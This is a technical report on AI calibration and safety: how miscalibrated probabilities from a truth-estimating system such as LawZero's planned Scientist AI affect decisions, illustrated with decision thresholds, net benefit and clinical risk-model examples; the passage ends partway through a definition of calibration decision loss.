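# Is a Truth-Estimating AI System Safe to Act on if Its Probabilities Are Miscalibrated?

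## Truth probabilities, calibration and what safety means here

A truth-estimating AI system estimates the probability that a statement is true. The statement can concern the weather, a diagnosis, a borrower's solvency or the effects of a planned action. A doctor might use the probability to decide whether to order a test, a bank to decide whether to refuse a loan, and a program to decide whether to block a command. If the system assigns 99% to statements of a certain kind and only 91% of them turn out to be true, everyone who relies on those probabilities is using numbers that are too high. Whether that makes the system unsafe to act on depends on where its probabilities are wrong and what people do with them.

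LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is planning a system called Scientist AI. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the example input to its central component, the Predictor, is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and the output is 0.05. This number approximates a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting belief and the available data by the rules of probability. Software around the Predictor can withhold the number and return a "no prediction" symbol if releasing it looks too risky. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how the training would work and prove a theorem about the Predictor's safety, but they give part of the design as a list of requirements and not yet as an algorithm. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*,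 published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that another AI system's action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

The Predictor's 0.05 is a probability about the rain, whereas a language model computes the probability of the next word given the words so far. A language model can therefore assign a high probability to a popular falsehood simply because people often write it.

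Most of what follows doesn't depend on LawZero's design, because a chatbot asked for a percentage gives the same kind of number and raises the same question.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 80% of the statements it puts at 80% are true. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines this formally. If y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and p(x) is the probability the system attaches to case x, then the system is perfectly calibrated when E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that it states. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of statements. If the system gives a 5% probability that New Year's Day will be wet in Montreal, a wet day would not show that 5% was wrong, because one in twenty of the statements it puts at 5% should be true.

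Suppose a system has rated 100 statements, and someone has since found out which of them were true.

| Stated probability | Statements | Of these, true | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |

This system is overconfident, meaning that it states probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies justify. Comparing overall averages would not reveal this, because the errors at the two ends cancel. The mean stated probability is 50%, and exactly half of the statements are true.

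The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by how often the system states each probability. In this example, the ECE is (40 × 15 + 20 × 0 + 40 × 15) / 100 = 12 points, or 0.12.

Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well the system separates true statements from false ones, whatever numbers it attaches to them. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we draw one true and one false statement at random from the table, the true one has the higher number 60% of the time, and the two tie 28% of the time. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUROC of 0.74, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

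A system can be calibrated and still be useless. If it answers 50% to each of 100 statements and half of them are true, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its answers give nobody a reason to treat any statement differently from any other. More generally, as Simeone (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the base rate, the overall share of true cases, is calibrated by construction. Such a predictor lacks what *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls sharpness or refinement, the information its predictions carry. The same work notes that calibration and sharpness are in tension, since more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated.

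If we relabel the first system's answers so that every 90% becomes 75% and every 10% becomes 25%, its ECE falls from 0.12 to zero. Its AUROC stays at 0.74 because the order of the statements has not changed. The original system's ranking was already useful, but its probabilities were too extreme.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, comparing two models that British doctors could use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. On data from 2 million patients, the models discriminated almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2–2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% cut-off, doctors would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment using QRISK2, and 206 using NICE Framingham. Someone who chose between the models on discrimination alone would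 pick NICE Framingham and nearly double the number of men treated.

A miscalibrated system can also be underconfident. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an image classifier that judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. It was right about 94% of the time, but its probabilities were rather far from 0% and 100%. Researchers had trained it on human judgments, and it had learned a human level of certainty instead of one that matched its own accuracy. A calibrated system with 94% accuracy has to give extreme probabilities most of the time, so extreme probabilities indicate overconfidence only when they are more extreme than the system's record supports.

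A miscalibrated system that distinguishes true statements from false ones well is often better than a calibrated system that can't distinguish them at all. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (lower is better), reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish. The always-50% system scores 0.25 on the 100 statements. The overconfident one scores 0.218, of which 0.018 comes from its miscalibration, so after relabelling it would score 0.200. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives a starker example. In a place where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster always says 50%. Another says 0% or 100% on 99 days in 100 and is always right on those days. On the remaining days it says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or 51% when the true rate is 49%. The second forecaster is miscalibrated,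 but no decision-maker would do worse on average by following it instead of the first, whatever the payoffs.

That result depends on the errors being tiny and in the middle of the scale. The system in the table doesn't meet either condition. Suppose a person gains 1 unit by acting on a true statement and loses 4 by acting on a false one. If they act on the forty statements rated at 90%, they should expect 36 to be true and 4 false, for a gain of 20. In fact 30 are true and 10 are false, so they lose 10. With the always-50% system, they would have acted on none of the forty and lost nothing.

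### Honest and still miscalibrated

LawZero's case for its design rests on honesty, meaning that the Predictor is supposed to report its own estimate without distorting it to bring about some effect. Honesty alone does not make the estimate reliable. The published summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, comes close to suggesting that it does: "When such a system expresses high confidence, we can trust it." (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) We may be able to trust such a system not to lie, but a claim about how often its confident answers are true needs a further argument.

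For example, a forecaster has no idea whether a minister has resigned, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A news agency reports the resignation, and given the agency's record, the report should move the odds to 10 to 1, or 91%. Two newspapers reprint the agency's story. The forecaster reads both, treats them as independent reports and multiplies: 10 × 10 = 100 to 1, or 99%. Over many such cases, the stories will turn out true 91% of the time. The forecaster sincerely believes the 99% estimate, but it is too high because it counts the same evidence twice.

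In the formal paper, which is more careful than the talk summary, Bengio and colleagues define "honest" as calibrated, fair and non-strategic, but add that an honest system in this sense can still be wrong. The posterior can be mistaken if there is too little data, the starting belief is bad or the model's assumptions do not fit the world, and limited computing power keeps the Predictor from matching the posterior exactly. "Calibrated" is therefore best read as a target. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states that the safety case does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

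Conversely, a good calibration score does not prove that a system is honest. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a predictor can often lower its measured error by stating the base rate every time instead of its actual estimates. Suppose a system gives each of 100 statements a slightly different probability close to 50%, and every probability is correct. If the evaluator treats each distinct probability as its own group, each group contains one statement, which is either true or false, so the gap between the stated probability and the outcome is always close to 50 points. A system that gives exactly 50% each time has a single group of 100, where chance alone produces a gap of about 4 points. In practice, evaluators pool nearby probabilities into bins, which greatly reduces the effect but does not remove the incentive to misreport. The paper finds this incentive in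 other established calibration measures too, whatever the sample size. A developer who trains a system only to minimise ECE may therefore get one whose probabilities carry very little information.

### An overconfident system with halved log-odds

It is easier to trace how a calibration error affects a decision using one system with one known fault. The fault is easiest to describe in log-odds. The log-odds of a statement with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1−p). Probabilities of 99% and 99.9% look nearly the same, but their log-odds are 4.60 and 6.91, about as far apart as those of 50% and 91%. The wider gap is useful here because a system that is right 99.9% of the time makes a tenth as many mistakes as one that is right 99% of the time.

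The example is a system whose log-odds are twice as large as they should be. To get the true frequency, halve them:

log-odds of the true frequency = ½ × log-odds of the stated probability

Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A stated 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The square root of 99 is 9.95, and odds of 9.95 to 1 correspond to a probability of 9.95/10.95, or 91%. For a stated 99.9%, the odds are 999 to 1, the square root is 31.6, and the resulting probability is 31.6/32.6, or 97%. If the system assigns a harm a probability of 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 999, the square root is 1 to 31.6, and the resulting probability is 1/32.6, or 3.1%.

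| Stated probability | Log-odds | Half of that | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −3.45 | 3.1% |
| 1% | −4.60 | −2.30 | 9.1% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.10 | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.30 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.45 | 97% |

The 100 statements above came from this system. The forecaster with the two newspapers has the same fault, because counting every piece of evidence twice doubles the log-odds if the starting odds are even.

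Measured in percentage points, the error shrinks towards the ends of the scale, from 15 points at 90% to 8 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%. But it grows as a multiple of the expected mistakes. Statements at 90% are false 2.5 times as often as stated, those at 99% nine times as often, and those at 99.9% about thirty-one times as often. ECE measures the error in percentage points, so if the system met only questions to which it assigned 99.9% or 0.1%, its ECE would be 0.03, a quarter of the 0.12 in the first table. It would then look better calibrated, even though it would be more misleading for a reader who cares about rare disasters. For a statement to be true 99% of the time, this system would have to assign it a probability of 99.99%.

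The factor of one half in the example here is within the range of published estimates. Statisticians estimate the factor by fitting a straight line on the log-odds scale. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction markets, writes the line as logit(P(y = 1)) = a + b · logit(p), where "logit" means log-odds. The intercept a measures a general lean towards yes or no. When a is near zero, a slope b below 1 means overconfidence, and the example has a = 0 and b = 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues report a slope of 0.63 for a model of coronary artery disease when doctors in Innsbruck tested it on their own patients. In the white-blood-cell experiment of *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, novices judging the images began with average slopes of about 0.28. For language models, engineers often divide the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature, and with two possible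 answers a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds exactly. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, needed a temperature of 3.3 on two-option questions about latitude, which corresponds to a slope of 0.30 and is considerably more overconfident than the example.

The halved log-odds are a deliberately simple case, in which overconfidence is the only cause if a decision goes wrong. Real systems are messier. The coronary model also had an intercept of −1.04, so it overestimated risk in general as well as exaggerating the extremes. A straight line may fit well in the middle of the scale but badly at the far ends, where data are scarcest. We also should not expect the slope to stay the same when the questions change.

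### Two tests of safety

"Safe" could mean many things for a system that only outputs a number. Two tests cover most of what people want from the word:

1. Do decisions made with the system turn out no worse, on average, than decisions made without it?
2. Does the chance of a severe loss stay under a set limit?

The first is a comparison with a baseline, a kind of argument engineers have long used. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may not add risk compared with the existing state of the art. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a typical modern wording: a system's misclassification rate is not higher than that of the human baseline, at 95% confidence. They reviewed 112 studies and found that people making such arguments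 frequently don't state whether the baseline itself was shown to be safe.

The choice of baseline can decide the answer. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list baselines that AI developers use, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that a shifting baseline can let the total risk creep up without anyone noticing. This report uses a fixed baseline, which is what the same people or programs would have done if they had never seen the system's probability estimate. They might have relied on their own judgment, used an older tool or taken no action.

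Whether a truth-estimating system is safe also depends on the payoffs, so it makes sense to call one safe only for particular decisions. The system failed the first test when the person acting on the forty statements at 90% lost 10 units. If each mistake had lost 1 unit instead of 4, the same decisions would have gained 30 − 10 = 20 units, and the system would have passed with the same miscalibration.

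The second test requires a definition of severe loss, a limit on its probability, and a unit of exposure, but no baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI systems seldom state limits in this form. They mostly set thresholds on what a model can do, using capability as a proxy for risk. Whoever deploys a truth-estimating system will therefore usually have to choose a limit without an industry figure to copy.

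Decision theory has the same distinction. Simeone contrasts an agent that maximises its average payoff with one that maximises its value-at-risk, the payoff it can count on with a fixed high probability, say 99%. The second test instead fixes the unacceptable loss and measures its probability.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a company lets a software agent carry out an action whenever the overconfident system puts the chance of severe harm at 0.1%. Each action earns 1 unit, a severe harm costs 20, and the company would not run the agent without the system. The harm actually happens 3.1% of the time, so the average result is 1 − 0.031 × 20 = 0.38 units per action. The company would earn nothing without the system, so the system passes the first test. If the company's limit is a 1% chance of severe harm per action, the system fails the second test, because the actual rate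 is about three times the limit. The risk also depends on how many actions are counted. Over twenty such actions, if the harms are independent, the chance of at least one is about 46%, compared with the 2% implied by the stated probability.

A system that overestimates harm can also pass the second test while making the company's decisions worse on average. If it assigns every action a 5% chance of harm, the agent never acts, so no action can cause a severe loss. But if those actions were profitable before the company bought the system, the company now loses that profit.

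Here, "safe" means passing both tests for a stated use. Averages alone are particularly hard to justify to the public. According to a University of York discussion of automated driving, arguing from an overall positive balance of risk resembles "average utilitarianism" and is unlikely to win social and legal acceptance when people consider an accident that someone could have avoided.

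## How a probability becomes an action

People turn a probability into an action by comparing it with a threshold. In an example from *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a model estimates that a patient has a 40% risk of prostate cancer. If no one knows whether 40% is high enough to justify a biopsy, the model can't help anyone decide.

### The action threshold

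Suppose that acting gains G if a statement is true and loses L if it is false, both compared with not acting. If the statement is true with probability p, the expected payoff of acting is

pG − (1 − p)L

Not acting has a payoff of zero, so acting is better when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives

p > L/(L + G)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. In odds, the rule is to act when p/(1 − p) exceeds L/G. The person in the earlier example who stood to gain 1 unit or lose 4 had a threshold of 4/5, or 80%. The forty statements rated at 90% were above this threshold, but only 75% of them were true, which is below it.

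G and L depend on what the person would otherwise do. Suppose a bet wins or loses 1 unit, and the alternative is a certain gain of 0.5. Compared with that alternative, the person is 0.5 better off if they win the bet and 1.5 worse off if they lose it. The threshold is then 1.5/2, or 75%, instead of 50%.

*Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) gives the same formula for medicine. G is the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the disease or event, and L is the harm of treating one who would not. A doctor doesn't have to put a number on each, because only their ratio matters. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests asking how many biopsies the doctor would recommend, at most, to find one cancer. If the answer is five, the doctor accepts four unnecessary biopsies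 for one useful one, and the threshold is 20%. A 2013 American guideline recommends statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 7.5%. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) points out that this threshold implies that the benefit to someone who would have had a heart attack or stroke is about 12 times the harm to someone who would not.

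The threshold also falls as the action becomes more effective. The step-by-step guide describes a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of the people who take it. For a patient whose heart attack risk is p, the drug lowers that risk by 0.1p and adds a 0.01 risk of the side effect, so it is worth taking when p is above 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

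No amount of data about a system's predictions and their outcomes can supply this information, which is why *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* argues against calculating an "optimal" threshold from such data alone. A cut-off that separates "high risk" from "low risk" is not yet an action threshold, because the same probability can be high enough for one action and far too low for another. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts hospital deaths among patients in neurological intensive care. At the cut-off used in the external test, nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk survived to discharge. A 30% risk of death may well justify closer monitoring, but the paper warns against using the cut-off to limit treatment or withdraw life support.

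### The overconfident system at two thresholds

The example system from the previous section outputs log-odds that are twice as large as they should be. Suppose a user gains 1 unit by acting on a true statement and loses 1 by acting on a false one, so the threshold is 50%. If the system assigns a statement a probability of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. Halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds, which gives 2 to 1, so such statements are true 67% of the time. The user expects to gain 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 units by acting, but the correct expected gain is 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.33. This is still positive, so the user is right to act. At this threshold the system never causes a wrong decision, because halving the log-odds moves a probability towards 50% but never past it.

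Now suppose that acting on a true statement still gains 1 unit but acting on a false one loses 99. The threshold for acting is then 99%, and the system gives a statement a probability of 99.5%. The user calculates an expected payoff of 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 99 = +0.5 and acts. But the actual odds are the square root of the stated odds, so 199 to 1 becomes 14.1 to 1, and such statements are true only 93.4% of the time. The real expected payoff is 0.934 × 1 − 0.066 × 99, or about −5.6. The same error can occur at the other end of the scale. A guardrail that allows any command with a stated chance of harm below 1% will allow one that the system puts at 0.5%, although such commands cause harm 6.6% of the time.

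In both cases the stated probability was too high, but the error changed the decision only in the second, where the threshold for acting lay between the true and stated probabilities. If a mistake does k times as much harm as a success does good, acting is worthwhile when the true odds exceed k to 1. This system's stated odds are the square of the true odds, so acting is worthwhile only when the stated odds exceed k² to 1. Someone who takes the stated odds at face value will therefore act mistakenly when they are between k and k² to 1.

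| Loss for each unit of gain | Threshold | Stated probabilities that wrongly lead to action | Real payoff just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% to 94.1% | −0.67 |
| 9 | 90% | 90% to 98.8% | −1.5 |
| 99 | 99% | 99% to 99.99% | −8.1 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 99.9% to 99.9999% | −29.7 |

The last column gives the average payoff from acting on a statement that only just clears the threshold, where the user expects to break even. The range of dangerous probabilities looks narrower further down the table, but the losses grow. The threshold is close to 1 when a mistake is much worse than a missed opportunity, and close to 0 when a missed opportunity is much worse. High-stakes decisions therefore tend to have thresholds at the ends of the scale, where overconfidence distorts the odds most. When the threshold is close to 0, the system causes people to hold back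 when they should act. With a threshold of 10%, for example, they would ignore statements that the system puts between 1.2% and 10%, although more than 10% of them are true.

Calibration would not make the 99% threshold acceptable to everyone. Acting on statements that are true exactly 99% of the time still loses 99 units in one case out of a hundred. The formula maximises the average payoff, so a user who accepts only a less than 1% chance of such a severe loss needs a higher threshold.

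The 50% threshold is harmless here only because the example system happens to be accurate at 50%. Other overconfident systems are accurate at other probabilities. In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers simulated a disease that affects 20% of patients and a model with a slope of 0.25 on the log-odds scale, which makes it more overconfident than the example system. The model's predicted risk matched the actual risk at about 28%. They found that miscalibration generally did the least damage at thresholds close to the overall event rate.

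Mishra and colleagues prove a more general result. Among all the ways to relabel a system's probabilities while keeping the statements in the same order, those that lead to the best decisions at a given threshold are the ones calibrated at that threshold. A user with a 50% threshold doesn't need to care whether 99% really means 91%. But a truth-estimating system may give the same 99% to many users with different thresholds, and an error that one can ignore may ruin another. The next section considers how large the loss can be across all possible decisions.

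The result also assumes that the threshold reflects the real payoffs. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) describes what can happen if it doesn't. Suppose a treatment is effective and costs almost nothing, so that everyone should have it, but a guideline reserves it for people at high risk. A model that overestimates risk will then do more good than a calibrated one, because doctors who use it treat more people. The model shouldn't get credit for this, since lowering the threshold would do at least as much good.

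### Net benefit

To judge a system on many statements at once, we can add up the results of acting on every statement above the threshold. Let TP (true positives) be the number of those statements that are true and FP (false positives) the number that are false. The total payoff is TP × G − FP × L. Dividing it by G and by the number of statements n gives the net benefit. At a threshold t, L/G equals t/(1 − t), so the formula needs only the threshold:

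NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

A net benefit of 0.20 is as good as acting on 20 true statements in every 100 and on no false ones.

Two simple policies serve as baselines. Never acting has a net benefit of zero. Always acting has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), where π is the share of all statements that are true. Always acting is better than never acting when t is below π, worse when t is above π, and equally good when t = π.

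The 100 statements from the previous section, half of which were true, show all of this.

| Threshold | Following the system | Always acting | Never acting | Following the system after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.350 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 80% | −0.100 | −1.500 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 50%, the system is useful and its miscalibration does no harm. At 80%, the user would do better never to act, and at 20%, the user would do better to act on everything, including statements labelled 10%. The last column shows the results after changing the 10% and 90% labels to the true frequencies, 25% and 75%. The relabelled system is never worse than either simple policy, but at 20% and 80% it only matches the better of the two, because it doesn't separate true statements from false ones well enough to help.

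Statisticians often plot net benefit against the threshold, in a graph called a decision curve. The curve is useful when people disagree about the threshold, but Kerr and colleagues warn against using it to pick one. Net benefit usually falls as the threshold rises, so choosing the curve's highest point would favour low thresholds regardless of the payoffs.

Kerr and colleagues also point out that net benefit uses the same G for every true statement and the same L for every false one, which is a strong assumption when different groups use the same system. In one of their examples, a population is made up of two groups, the first with a threshold of 40% and the second with a threshold of 60%. Two models have nearly the same net benefit curves for the whole population, but taken separately, the first group does better with model I (0.202 against 0.143) and the second group with model II (0.191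 against 0.140).

### Why over- and underestimation fail in different places

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites net benefit in a form that makes the failures easier to understand. If s is the share of statements on which the user acts, then

NB(t) = s/(1 − t) × (share of those statements that are true − t)

At the 80% threshold in the table, the user acts on 40% of the statements, and 75% of those are true. The formula gives 0.4/0.2 × (0.75 − 0.80) = −0.10, as before. Using a system is therefore better than never acting exactly when the proportion of statements above the threshold that are true is greater than t. Hoessly shows that using it is better than always acting exactly when the proportion of statements below the threshold that are true is less than t.

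Kerr and colleagues give a simple example of overestimation. Doctors should treat patients whose risk is above 6%, but the model they use doubles every risk. Patients with predicted risks between 6% and 12% really have risks between 3% and 6%, so treating them does more harm than good. If there are enough of these patients, fewer than 6% of the whole treated group would have fallen ill without treatment, and it would have been better to treat nobody. This can happen only if fewer than 6% of all patients would fall ill. If 10% would, then even if the model leads doctors to treat everyone, the treated group's average risk is 10%, which is still above the threshold.

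Underestimation has the opposite effect. If the model halves every risk, patients with predicted risks between 3% and 6% have true risks between 6% and 12%, but their doctors leave them untreated. If there are enough of these patients, the average risk in the untreated group is above 6%, and treating everyone would have been better. When the model ranks patients correctly, this can happen only if more than 6% of all patients have the disease.

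An overconfident model can fail in both ways, because it overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. Van Calster and Vickers checked this by simulating 500,000 patients at a time, calculating their true risks and then distorting them without changing their order. Overconfident models did worse than treating everyone at some thresholds below the event rate, and worse than treating no one at some thresholds above it. Underconfident models lost some benefit but never did worse than either policy. When an underconfident model gives a patient a high risk, the true risk is even higher, so the doctor has more reason to act on it. Miscalibration also mattered less in models with better discrimination, meaning those that better separated the sick from the healthy.

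Van Calster and Vickers then tested a real model whose slope, 0.53, is close to that of the example system. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes from the abdomen, but the operation doesn't help if the nodes contain only benign tissue. The model estimates the probability that the tissue is benign. Van Calster and Vickers developed it on 150 patients from a Norwegian hospital, where 52% had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients from Indiana, where only 27% did. In Indiana, the model was worse than classifying everyone as benign at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than classifying no one as benign at thresholds between 65% and 90%. The upper range is probably the one that matters to a surgeon, because someone who considers leaving cancer behind four times as bad as operating unnecessarily has a threshold of 80%. After recalibration,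 the model no longer did worse than either policy, but Van Calster and Vickers fitted and tested the correction on the same patients, which makes the result look better than it should.

General overestimation can be much larger than this. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* concerns the risk of large coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mostly affects children. The developers added extra copies or examples of the rare cases to help the model learn, which made aneurysms seem far more common than they are. Before correction, only about one aneurysm occurred for every 18 that the model predicted. The calibration slope was 0.94, so the model barely exaggerated the extremes, and nearly all of the error was a shift in one direction. After the developers lowered all the probabilities, using the model was better than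 either treating everyone or treating nobody at thresholds between 1% and 28%. Above 28%, where the model still overestimated risk, it was no better than treating nobody.

Observed results can also fall on the wrong side of a threshold by chance. Hoessly therefore recommends reporting the uncertainty around net benefit. Hoessly also notes that a system can beat both simple policies overall but do worse than one of them in a subgroup.

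### Two models of cardiovascular risk

In the British comparison of QRISK2–2011 and NICE Framingham, such an error would lead doctors using NICE Framingham to treat an extra 96 men in every 1,000. Van Calster and colleagues explain that these men cleared the 20% cut-off because NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so fewer than 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% actually had an event.

The figures come from *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012), which tested the models on patients from general practices. Only 8.7% of the men and 6.6% of the women developed cardiovascular disease, so the 20% threshold was well above the event rate, where overestimation can make using a model worse than treating nobody. According to Van Calster and Vickers, this happened with NICE Framingham at thresholds of about 20% and higher.

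An earlier comparison, *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales*, can be used to estimate the harm. A modified Framingham score put 112,156 patients at or above 20% risk, and QRISK2 put 46,094 of them below 20%. The observed ten-year risk among those 46,094 was 16.6%, so of every 1,000 such patients, 166 would have an event and 834 would not. A 20% treatment threshold implies that an unnecessary treatment does a quarter as much harm as a useful one does good. Treating all 1,000 would therefore have a net benefit of 166 − 834/4, or about −42, which is a net harm equal in size to the benefit of 42 useful treatments.

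Besides overestimating risk, the Framingham score put 11,962 patients below 20% whom QRISK2 had put above that level. Their observed risk was 23.3%, so by the same standard they should have had treatment. Part of the difference between the models therefore lies in how they rank people, and relabelling the Framingham probabilities would not have removed that part.

According to *Developing clinical prediction models*, NICE, which issues treatment guidance in England, now recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment from a ten-year risk of 10%, calculated with a newer model, QRISK3. At that threshold, an unnecessary treatment counts for a ninth as much as a useful one. Treating the same 1,000 patients with a risk of 16.6% would give 166 − 834/9, or about +73, so overestimating their risk as 20% or more would no longer lead to a wrong decision.

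### When is miscalibration harmful?

Van Calster and Vickers call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of even one of two strategies, always treating or never treating. At the 80% threshold, the example system's net benefit of −0.10 is far better than the −1.50 from always acting, but the system still counts as harmful because never acting gives zero.

Some descriptions of the definition can be read as requiring a model to do worse than both policies, which would make the definition almost useless as a test for miscalibration. Under Hoessly's two conditions, a model does worse than both only if the share of true statements is lower than t among those it rates above the threshold and higher than t among those it rates below. The statements that the model rates as more probable would then be true less often than the others, which is a ranking failure that miscalibration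 alone cannot cause.

Mishra and colleagues, who include Kerr, object that even the definition with "either" is too lenient. They also count miscalibration as harmful when a model beats both simple policies but correcting it would substantially increase its net benefit. Their data include such a case, in which they applied the American cardiovascular risk calculator to 538 Black men in a long-running study of heart disease. The average predicted risk was 12.5%, but 7.1% of the men had an event. At the 7.5% threshold for statins, the calculator scored 0.175 on a scale where treating nobody scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Treating everyone would have scored about −0.06. The calculator therefore beat both policies, but the best possible relabelling of its probabilities would have scored an estimated 0.362, about twice as much. With so few men, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95%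 confidence interval for the calculator's own score runs from −0.08 to 0.43, so using it may not have been better than treating nobody.

Mishra and colleagues' definition helps a developer decide whether a system needs correcting, while Van Calster and Vickers' helps a user who could just as easily adopt a blanket policy. Neither definition exactly matches the first safety test, which a system passes if decisions are at least as good as those the same people would have made without it. At the 80% threshold, someone who would otherwise have acted on all 100 statements reduces the average loss from 1.50 to 0.10 by following the overconfident system. The system therefore passes the test, even though Van Calster and Vickers would call it harmful. Conversely, Hoessly notes that if a hospital already uses a good model, that model is the more relevant comparison, and a new one could beat both blanket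 policies and still make the hospital's decisions worse.

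## How much a calibration error can cost

The developer of a truth-estimating system can measure its expected calibration error (ECE), but users need to know how much harm they could suffer by acting on its miscalibrated probabilities. ECE is only loosely related to that harm.

### One forecast, two users

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% of the days in the second. Every forecast is off by 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20.

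Suppose a user gets a payoff of 1 for carrying an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. The user does best to carry it when the chance of rain is above 50%. Now suppose the system states 40% when the true chance is 20%, and 60% when the true chance is 80%. The user leaves the umbrella at home in the first case and carries it in the second, just as they would with correct forecasts, so the error doesn't reduce this user's payoff.

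A second user has the same payoffs but can also take a taxi, which is worth 0.61 in any weather. When the forecast is 40%, leaving the umbrella at home seems to be worth 0.60 but is really worth 0.80. The same is true of carrying it when the forecast is 60%. The user therefore takes a taxi every day and loses 0.19 a day because of the miscalibration.

### Swap regret

Theorists measure such losses as regret, which is how much more someone could have earned by following a different rule. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. External regret compares a person's results with those of one fixed action, such as carrying an umbrella every day. Swap regret compares them with the results of consistently replacing some actions with others, such as carrying the umbrella on every day the person left it at home. Swap regret is never smaller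 than external regret, because replacing every action with the same one is also a consistent replacement.

In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra connected swap regret to calibration. Predictions are calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts them has swap regret, whatever that person's payoffs are. Trusting a prediction means taking the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct.

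A user who trusts a calibrated system has no swap regret. If 40% of the statements rated at 40% are true, the action that looks best at 40% is the best one for that group, so no replacement would improve on it. Conversely, any miscalibration causes swap regret in the following decision. Suppose a user names a number a between 0 and 1 and earns 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A user who trusts the system repeats its number. If statements rated at 40% are true 20% of the time, this user would have earned more by replacing every 0.4 with 0.2, and so has swap regret.

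The taxi user, however, has none, because every forecast leads to the same action and no single replacement for "taxi" would have done better. The user could have gained only by acting differently on forecasts of 40% and 60%.

### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu's measure, the calibration decision loss (CDL), counts the taxi user's loss too. It takes three steps to define:

1. Choose a decision problem and calculate the average payoff of someone who trusts the stated probabilities.
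2. Replace each stated probability with the observed frequency, let the person choose again, and calculate how much the average payoff rises.
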